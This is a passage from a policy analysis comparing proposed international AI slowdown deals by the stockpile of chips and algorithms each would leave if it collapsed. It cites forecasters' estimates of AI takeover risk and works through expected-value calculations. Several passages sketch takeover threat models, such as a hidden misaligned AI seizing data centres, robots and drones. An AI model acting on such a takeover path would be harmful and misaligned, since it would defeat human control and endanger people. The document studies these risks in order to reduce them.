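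The sacrifice is so large because destroying the data centres would not be enough. On the forecast Davidson quotes, factories would add about 80 times the 2030 stock of compute during 2032, so if they survived, they could replace the entire 2030 stock in less than five days. Both sides would have to destroy the factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that the chip company Nvidia persuaded the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects overwhelming pressure against this much greater sacrifice.

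If both sides went through with it, they would race on roughly the chips of 2030, but with all the research published since. If they destroyed only the data centres, they would delay the faster race by a few weeks or months. If they did nothing, whoever moved first could use the whole stock of chips and every banned algorithm that same day.

### Freezing chips and advancing through software

Davidson's alternative would keep the number of chips fixed and let AI advance slowly through better software. This would remove most of this danger, because anyone who broke the deal would have about as many chips as at the start and few unused algorithms, since most of the permitted ones would already be in use.

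Davidson argues that this order is easier to reverse, which matters because governments will learn a great deal as they go. Today nobody knows whether they could detect a breach and destroy data centres quickly enough, whether they would let AI decide to destroy them, or whether they could eliminate secret projects. If the answers favour adding chips, governments could still switch, although Davidson admits this would take a while.

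The argument is sound for chips, but it overlooks that ideas are even harder to take back. If five years of software progress leaks to a secret project, governments can't take it back by changing policy. Starting with software therefore keeps one option open but closes off another.

How much the policy can prevent depends on secrecy. Davidson would strengthen security and favour algorithms that work well only with a great deal of compute, so that a small project would gain little from stealing them. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important past algorithmic improvements worked better at larger scales, which makes this approach more plausible. Companies could also design software and chips together so that the software would run very inefficiently on other hardware. But secrecy would mean giving up much of the openness that Plan A relies on to catch unsafe research.

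A reader of the Forethought essay objected that software progress is hard to predict. Someone might invent a kind of AI that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning on the job, and slow progress would suddenly become fast. This danger is real, but it isn't a reason to prefer Plan A, which can't rule out such a discovery either. A participant in the forum discussion pointed out that a breakthrough would have much larger effects under Plan A, because many more chips would be available to run it.

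The reader also objects that governments would find software hard to regulate. They can count chips, but they would have to judge every proposed algorithm and agree with their rivals about it. Plan A needs many of the same judgements, but the task is probably harder under software scaling because regulators would have to keep approving improvements instead of refusing most of them.

### Letting a shortage of chips do the work

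The proponent of Plan A*, who spent months working on Plan A, expects a shortage of chips to slow algorithmic research without much direct regulation. He thinks the shortage alone would add 15 to 30 years in many possible worlds.

He doesn't derive the figure, but it would require algorithmic progress to slow. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient every year, they would improve by about seven orders of magnitude in 15 years and 14 in 30. Forethought guesses that only 6 to 16 orders of magnitude are available in total once AI can do all the research. At that rate, a company with today's chips could probably build something extremely dangerous long before 30 years had passed. To keep the improvement over 15 years to a thousandfold, progress would have to slow from threefold to about 1.6-fold a year.

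Restricting compute might also slow algorithmic progress if large training runs cause much of what looks like algorithmic progress. This would be much less likely once AI could do the research, unless a shortage of compute for experiments prevented a software intelligence explosion. Plan A* therefore works best if sceptics of such an explosion are right about compute bottlenecks. If they are wrong, an explosion could begin on existing chips while the restriction was still in force, and governments would need some way to regulate algorithms after all.

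A collapse of Plan A* would be far less sudden than a collapse of Plan A. Companies could start using better algorithms immediately, but they would have to manufacture additional chips. If the stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, as it has recently, it would take nearly four years to grow a hundredfold. Under Plan A, a stock of that size would already exist in 2033.

### Dismantling chip production

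Another participant asked why governments with enough political will for Plan A shouldn't go further and destroy a large part of the existing chips, the factories, and the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. They could also destroy the equipment that makes those machines and disperse the teams who know how to use it. He estimated that even if every country raced at full speed after the deal broke down, rebuilding the supply chain and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. Governments could use those years to revive the deal.

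The best evidence offered for such a long delay is China's effort to build an EUV machine, which a participant who wanted to ban lithography machines noted had been under way since roughly 2019. A team that included former engineers of ASML, the company that makes these machines, reportedly finished a prototype in 2025, and the government wants it to produce working chips by 2028. If it meets that target, the effort will have taken about nine years, with state support and access to part of the existing supply chain.

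The comparison is still imperfect. China had to learn methods that another company kept secret, whereas a country rebuilding its own industry might have documents, retired experts, and help from capable AI models running on whatever chips remained. This participant would also shut down the older deep-ultraviolet machines, which would take chip-making back to about the level of 2005. He conceded that this would be politically much harder than shutting down AI alone, because it would affect every kind of computer.

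Kokotajlo thought dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried about secret projects. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips gives a country little advantage when legal chips are plentiful, but it might be the most powerful cluster anywhere in a world without chip factories. He imagined negotiators in 2040 still arguing over how to restart AI safely while a secret project was a few years from automating AI research. The project had made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient since 2030. If the gain were 100 times, its 100,000 chips would do the work of ten million chips running 2030 algorithms.

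The proposer was less afraid of this. He expected neither government to start a secret project, because both would have just shown how seriously they took the danger by destroying their own chip factories. If one did, he thought there was an over 70 per cent chance that spies would discover it, and that rivals would then very probably bomb it. He also believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, so a project begun in 2030 would struggle to continue until 2040 without new ones.

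In a dismantled world, even a successful secret project would have less to work with than under Plan A. A hidden AI smarter than any legal one might take over a few per cent of Plan A's huge data centres, then use the existing robots and drones. After dismantling, it would have to build an industrial base first, and others would probably notice.

A third participant objected that fear of AI doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. If both governments think AI is very dangerous, they will agree to a lower limit, but each could still gain by secretly going slightly beyond it. The proposer answered that countries sometimes honour commitments even when cheating would benefit them. That is true, but it isn't something to rely on for decades. Chip wear is a better reply, if the five-year figure is right, because it would limit a secret project whatever its government intended.

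The same shortage of chips would leave people with little help from AI during the delay, so dismantling mainly suits someone who expects politics and theory to improve over several decades.

### Halting training but keeping the chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a halt that could last for decades. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only if inspectors approved and monitored them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside a monitored site. People could keep using existing models, including some, such as DeepSeek-R1, whose training exceeded the 10²⁴ limit.

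The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would soon undermine limits on chips. If algorithms kept tripling in efficiency every year, after five years 16 chips would be as useful as about 3,900 are now. A single invention could make the limits obsolete sooner. Scher and colleagues think the ban is enforceable, partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could protect whistleblowers.

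The agreement's weak point, if it ends, is the chips it leaves in place. It tracks new chips but doesn't ban making them, so the stock could keep growing while training runs are, in effect, strictly capped. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would pass the 10²⁴-operation limit in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that openly abandoned the agreement might be able to move quickly. They estimate that such a country might need a decade or more if governments had instead decommissioned the chips and the supply chain. They leave the chips in place to make the agreement politically possible and to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

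The plan by Scher and colleagues reduces the danger somewhat because it would stop development before any AI can automate AI research. Plan A pauses when AI can already do expert research, so an intelligence explosion could follow immediately if the pause broke down. If the earlier pause broke down, companies would first have to train an AI that can automate research, using mostly human researchers and algorithms that had hardly improved. They might do this within months if chips had accumulated during the pause, but other governments would have some time to react.

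### Slowing research inside companies

Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* offers a milder policy that a single country could adopt if its lead were large enough. He proposes a hard cap on each company's research compute, a tax that rises steeply as a company approaches the cap, and a separate limit on the size of any one training run. Companies could earn a higher cap by showing regulators that they could safely manage faster progress.

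Calero cares most about the period when AI is advanced enough for safety research to be especially useful but not yet very dangerous. A six-month pause that ends before this period would only postpone it, and the unused chips and algorithms might shorten it. He would therefore start the slowdown before the period began and raise the caps gradually until it ended.

A fixed cap on research compute would leave a much larger overhang than a cap that doubled every year. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research when the cap begins, and its total stock grows 3.3-fold a year. If a fixed cap ended after three years, the company could immediately increase its research compute 72-fold by taking chips away from customers. If the cap had doubled every year, the increase would be ninefold. Calero adds that a long slowdown might reduce demand for chips and so limit the build-up, though he isn't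 confident of this.

He also explains that a large overhang weakens a deal even before it fails, because as chips and algorithms improve, more companies and countries can afford to exceed the limit, and each would gain more by doing so. Governments might eventually have to restrict chip production or research. Calero would still not restrict chip factories, because he thinks the wider economic damage would be overwhelming.

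His caps would do little about secret state projects or foreign competitors. They apply to each company separately, so they hold back the leaders while others catch up. If the caps lapsed after several years, more companies might be able to start an intelligence explosion than when the caps began.

The table compares what each plan would leave behind if it failed. The restart times are rough estimates, and supporters of dismantling supplied the ones for that plan. Exposure to secret projects refers to the years when the deal is in force.

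| Plan | Overhang left | Time to restart | Exposure to secret projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, if nobody destroys the chips | Very large: about 100 times the 2030 stock by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040, plus banned algorithms | Immediate | Low to moderate: published algorithms help them, but they have few chips |
| Plan A, if both sides destroy chips, factories and robots | Moderate: reserves close to the pre-deal stock, plus all published algorithms | Immediate on the reserves, probably years for a large build-up | As above |
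| Software scaling | Small: the original chips, with most permitted algorithms already in use | Immediate on existing chips, years for many more | High unless governments keep algorithms secret |
| Plan A* | Small: a restricted stock of chips, with algorithms already in use | Immediate on existing chips, nearly four years for a hundredfold increase | High, because algorithms keep improving and may leak |
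| Dismantling chip production | Very small, apart from surviving chips and stored knowledge | 10 to 20 years | Uncertain: a hidden cluster would be unusually powerful, but its chips would wear out |
| Halt on training and research | Large in chips if production continues, small in algorithms | Hours to exceed the training limit, probably months to automate AI research | Moderate: the research ban gives them little to copy, but may be hard to enforce |
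| Layered caps on research compute | Moderate to large, depending on how fast the caps rise | Days or weeks, as companies move chips from customers to research | High: the caps aren't designed to stop them |

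## Expert estimates, and when a deal that may fail is still worth making

A plan whose failure would leave a dangerous stockpile behind can still be worth trying if it is unlikely to fail, or if disaster was likely anyway. Several people who designed or criticised Plan A have published relevant probabilities. Most are personal judgements rather than model outputs, and they often describe different events.

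### What forecasters expect from a deal

One member of the AI Futures Project has estimated a 95 per cent chance of a "great future" if the world follows a well-run Plan A for ten years, 50 per cent if harsh compute caps slow everything uniformly for ten years, and 20 per cent if nobody slows down. The second case assumes regulators can't tell safety research from capability research, so the caps hold back both.

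If a takeover never leads to a great future, subtracting each of these figures from 100 gives an upper limit on this forecaster's estimate of takeover risk: 5 per cent in the first case, 50 per cent in the second and 80 per cent in the third. The estimate itself could be lower, because a dictator with obedient AI or a war between great powers could also prevent a great future.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of takeover directly, putting it at 7 per cent under the plan with the most political support, also called Plan A, and at 75 per cent under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort to prevent takeover. He wrote nine months before the AI Futures Project published its scenario, so the 7 per cent applies to a general approach rather than to the scenario's specific details, such as data centres in Mongolia. Kokotajlo sees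 roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A, and thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the present race continues.

Much depends on how long a deal would last. One of Plan A's authors estimates a 50 per cent chance that it would break down or degrade significantly within ten years, a figure Friedman reports as roughly 48 per cent. A secret project could also overtake the deal or come close enough to force a response, which the member who gave the "great future" estimates considers 20 per cent likely. This forecaster expects slightly worse outcomes from a successful secret project than from a breakdown, but considers breakdown the bigger danger because it is much more likely.

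The 95 per cent figure applies only if neither of these things happens. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent. Multiplying that by 95 per cent gives a 38 per cent chance of a great future even if every failed deal ends badly, nearly twice the 20 per cent expected with no slowdown. Anyone who accepts all these estimates should want the deal, however dangerous the stockpile is. But that conclusion depends heavily on the pessimistic 20 per cent estimate. Someone who expects a 60 per cent chance of a great future with no deal should want one only if a failed deal would still leave at least a 37 per cent chance.

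These forecasters know one another's work well, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They have good records. For example, Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, ranked second among 413 entries for the accuracy of his AI forecasts in 2025, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But forecasting AI progress over a year is different from judging whether a treaty would survive until 2040.

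People outside this circle often start from different assumptions. The same review quotes the writer Timothy B. Lee, who finds the scenario so implausible that he hardly knows where to begin. It also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects that people and AI systems working together on alignment would settle on wrong answers. His main hope for the plan is that it might produce evidence alarming enough to make world leaders shut down AI development.

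Governments may never sign such a deal. Friedman reports that the people who wrote Plan A individually gave it only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said he was encouraged by the open letter from AI company employees. He also regretted that the scenario has little serious regulation before the deal with China, because he now thinks a working regulatory system at home would make such a deal easier to reach.

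### Dangerous AI without a boom in chip-making

To estimate how much warning the world would get by default, Greenblatt and Mallen ask whether leading developers could build AI capable of takeover before using AI to raise chip production to more than ten times its existing trend. They think there is about a 75 per cent chance that this is feasible, provided AI surpasses the top human experts before 2040, and about a 60 per cent chance that it will happen in practice. They expect to revise both numbers.

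The 75 per cent refers to takeover-capable AI, not to the chance of a takeover. Greenblatt and Mallen call an AI takeover-capable if it would have more than a 25 per cent chance of succeeding at a takeover, with suitable allies, in a world where nobody else had powerful AI. They also count takeovers in which the AI helps its developers or a foreign government seize power, not only those in which AI systems take control for themselves.

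The estimate also includes cases in which the number of chips can keep growing at the usual rate, and companies can buy a bigger share of existing production or convert factories that now make phone chips. A compute-growth restriction would block some of these routes, so the estimate is not the chance of an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. The more relevant figure for a fixed stock is the roughly 50 per cent chance, given in the discussion of the post, that software progress alone could become self-accelerating and run more than about five years ahead of its usual trend. The 50 per cent estimate rests partly on a guess, informed by a few poll questions, that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly.

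One reader of their post thought both numbers were too high. Chips, spending and algorithms have historically grown together, and the reader saw no reason for algorithms to start improving faster than the other two just as AI became capable of takeover.

If the reader is right, the default trajectory has a safeguard that a failed deal could remove. Companies would need a boom in chip-making before they could build takeover-capable AI. That would require new factories, which take a long time to build and which everyone would notice. The lithography company ASML and the Dutch government would also gain some say in what happened next. Under Plan A, much of this build-up happens during the deal. If the deal then failed, whoever controlled the chips could go ahead without waiting for factories or asking anyone for help.

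### How the answer depends on default risk

Davidson's essay for Forethought contrasts two default trajectories. In one, an intelligence explosion is coming and is 99 per cent likely to cause human extinction, so extra speed hardly matters. In the other, compute bottlenecks prevent an explosion and the risk of extinction is only 10 per cent, so a compute stockpile that made an explosion possible could do great harm.

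A simple rule covers both cases. Let h be the chance that a deal holds long enough to do its work. The deal lowers the risk of takeover if:

h × (risk if it holds) + (1 − h) × (risk if it fails) < default risk

Suppose h is 0.5, the default risk is 10 per cent and a deal that holds cuts this to 5 per cent. The first term is then 2.5 per cent, which leaves 7.5 per cent for the second. Since the deal has a 50 per cent chance of failing, it is worthwhile if the risk after failure is below 15 per cent. If the default risk is instead 99 per cent, the deal is worthwhile even if takeover is certain after failure, provided that a deal that holds brings the risk below 98 per cent.

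The table assumes that a deal halves the risk if it holds. It shows how high the risk after failure could be before the deal did more harm than good.

| Default risk | Risk if the deal holds | Limit if the deal has a 30% chance of holding | Limit with a 50% chance | Limit with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 12% | 15% | 30% |
| 30% | 15% | 36% | 45% | 90% |
| 50% | 25% | 61% | 75% | no limit |
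| 99% | about 50% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

A deal that is as likely to fail as to hold is still worth making if failure would raise the risk to less than one and a half times the default. If the deal has an 80 per cent chance of holding, the limit is three times the default. An optimist in Davidson's second case might think that a failed deal would raise the risk from 10 to 30 per cent. That person should support the deal only if it has more than an 80 per cent chance of holding. Plan A puts the chance at 50 per cent over ten years.

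Nobody knows which of Davidson's two cases is real. Suppose that if an explosion is coming anyway, the risk of takeover is 50 per cent without a deal, 10 per cent if a deal holds and 60 per cent if it fails. If no explosion is coming, suppose the risks are 10, 5 and 30 per cent respectively. A deal with a 50 per cent chance of holding then lowers the risk by 15 percentage points in the first case, from 50 to 35 per cent, but raises it by 7.5 points in the second, from 10 to 17.5 per cent.

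Because the possible gain is twice the possible loss, the deal is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the chance of the first case is above one in three. Greenblatt and Mallen's estimate of 50 per cent for self-accelerating software is above that threshold. Davidson's earlier estimate of 10 to 40 per cent for a large software explosion spans it, although he was estimating a somewhat different event. The risks in this example are invented, but they show why someone who doubts that an explosion is likely could still reasonably support a deal, since a deal does most of its good in the dangerous case.

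### Letting compute grow or holding it level

The same rule applies when comparing two kinds of deal. Having more chips provides more help from AI and allows a larger safety tax while a deal lasts, but makes it more dangerous if the deal fails. Suppose the default risk is 30 per cent and the two deals carry the risks below.

| | Risk if the deal holds | Risk if it fails | Overall risk with a 50% chance of holding | Overall risk with an 80% chance of holding |
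|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows | 5% | 40% | 22.5% | 12% |
| Compute is held level | 15% | 25% | 20% | 17% |

A deal that holds compute level and a deal that lets it grow are both better than no deal. Compared with holding compute level, letting it grow is 10 points safer if the deal lasts and 15 points more dangerous if it fails, so the two options are equally safe when the deal has a 60 per cent chance of lasting. Holding compute level is slightly safer if the deal has even odds, and letting it grow is clearly safer if the deal will probably last.

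Misjudging how likely the deal is to hold matters more if compute grows. In this example, each ten-point fall in the chance that the deal holds adds 3.5 points to the overall risk if compute grows, but only one point if compute stays level. Governments that let compute grow should therefore be willing to spend much more on keeping the deal in force.

The two deals would probably not be equally durable either. Davidson thinks a stockpile makes a deal less stable, because cheating could bring victory within days. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that support for stopping altogether would fade, because a deal has to keep moving forward and give people some of the benefits of AI. Holding chips level while software improves would deliver some of those benefits, though fewer than Plan A's enormous economic growth. If both are right, these considerations have opposite effects on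 durability, and it is hard to say which would be stronger.

Plan A's threat to destroy the chips also changes the comparison. Destruction could bring the risk after failure down from 40 to 25 per cent, the level it would be if the chips had never existed. In that case, even with a 50 per cent chance that the deal holds, letting compute grow would be safer if the chance that someone carried out the threat was above one in three.

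The AI Futures Project's estimates favour compute growth far more strongly. The estimated chance of a great future is 45 percentage points higher with a well-run Plan A than with uniform compute caps. If each deal had a 50 per cent chance of lasting ten years, the caps would be better only if the chance of a great future was more than 45 points higher after they failed than after Plan A failed. Even if a failed Plan A left no chance of a great future, failed caps would have to leave a chance above 45 per cent, which is more than twice the 20 per cent expected with no slowdown.

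But Davidson's proposal differs from those caps, which hold back safety research along with everything else. He would let capabilities rise slowly through software, under regulators who could tell safety research from capabilities work. The 50 per cent figure therefore probably understates what a well-run restriction on chips could achieve. Davidson gives no probability for his own plan and says he isn't sure which approach is safer.

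A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion raised the same trade-off in response to the proposal to dismantle chip production. The participant argued that even if progress restarted very slowly after such a deal collapsed, the deal would achieve much less than Plan A if people hadn't advanced AI and used it heavily in the meantime. This is a good objection to a freeze at today's level of AI, but it is weaker against a freeze on chips that begins once AI can do expert research, because the existing chips could then run many AI researchers.

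### Early and late failure

If a deal has a 50 per cent chance of failing within ten years and the risk is constant, it has about a 7 per cent chance of failing each year. It then has about a 19 per cent chance of failing within the first three years, and a one in eight chance of lasting thirty. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* suggests that the choice between Plan A and a full shutdown may depend mainly on how long one expects a deal between the United States and China to last. At this rate, a shutdown meant to last fifty years would have about a 3 per cent chance of doing so without interruption.

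The danger would probably change over time. The early years look especially fragile. Friedman reports that essential parts of the inspection system don't exist yet, and the scenario gives governments only about three years to account for nearly all the world's chips. Better technology might help later. *Plan A by AI 2040* points out that in the scenario, the deal becomes more stable once lie detection works well on people, since a leader who wanted to cheat would need an excuse for refusing a test.

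Even good inspections can't remove every cause of failure. As Friedman argues, they can show whether a country has broken a rule but don't give it a reason to keep accepting the rules as its leaders, technology and relative power change. He recommends starting with narrower obligations and building in withdrawal periods. These periods could slow some collapses that would otherwise be sudden, giving rivals time to negotiate or prepare, though a government that was cheating in secret probably wouldn't give notice.

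Under Plan A, the stock of chips grows mostly before the alignment research needed to use it safely. In the forecast Davidson uses, the stock grows by four orders of magnitude between 2030 and 2040, including 2.8 in the first four years. But according to Astral Codex Ten, AI reaches the level of top human experts only in the mid-2030s, and the main alignment effort follows. If the plan collapsed around 2034, most of the growth in chips would therefore have happened, but little of the alignment research would have been done.

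The chips added after 2034 also speed up an explosion less than the multipliers suggest. If each tenfold increase in compute makes an explosion five times faster, one that would have taken a year takes about four days at the start of 2034 and 14 hours in 2040. If research steps that chips can't speed up add five weeks, as in the earlier example, the two explosions last about 39 and 36 days. An explosion in 2040 would then be only about three days shorter, after six more years of preparation.

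But a late failure has other dangers. More companies and countries would have enough chips to start their own intelligence explosion, and a misaligned AI could take over a vast robot economy instead of having to build one. Under Plan A, the safest years may therefore come after alignment research has produced results, but only if governments can still limit the number of projects and keep the robots secure.

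The timing of a deal's failure matters even if the total chance of failure stays the same. Suppose a deal has even odds of lasting ten years, and the risk of takeover is 5 per cent if it lasts, 40 per cent if it fails in the first three years, and 20 per cent if it fails later. If every failure comes early, the overall risk is 22.5 per cent. If every failure comes late, it is 12.5 per cent. A ten-year forecast therefore leaves out much of what one needs to judge a deal unless it includes when the deal is likely to fail.

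Supporters of dismantling chip production are more hopeful about the distant future. The participant who proposed it thought the next hundred years might bring as much progress towards democracy and peace as Europe has made since 1926. If America and China by then got along as well as France and Germany do today, they could restart AI development much more safely. He conceded that this argument is weaker if the deal is likely to break early.

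Uncertainty about how long a deal would last also supports Davidson's case for holding chips level first. The two deals in the last table illustrate this, assuming the agreement is equally likely to be fragile, with a 40 per cent chance of holding, or strong, with an 80 per cent chance. If governments commit to either policy from the start, the risk averages 19 per cent. If they hold compute level until they know how strong the agreement is, and let compute grow only if the agreement is strong, the average falls to 16.5 per cent. Governments that began by letting compute grow could get the same benefit only by destroying chips if the agreement proved fragile.

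This calculation leaves out the alignment research that more chips would have made possible in the meantime. It also assumes that governments can learn how strong the agreement is while the stock of chips is small. But a deal might look strong in those years because cheaters would gain little, then become fragile once the stock had grown a hundredfold.
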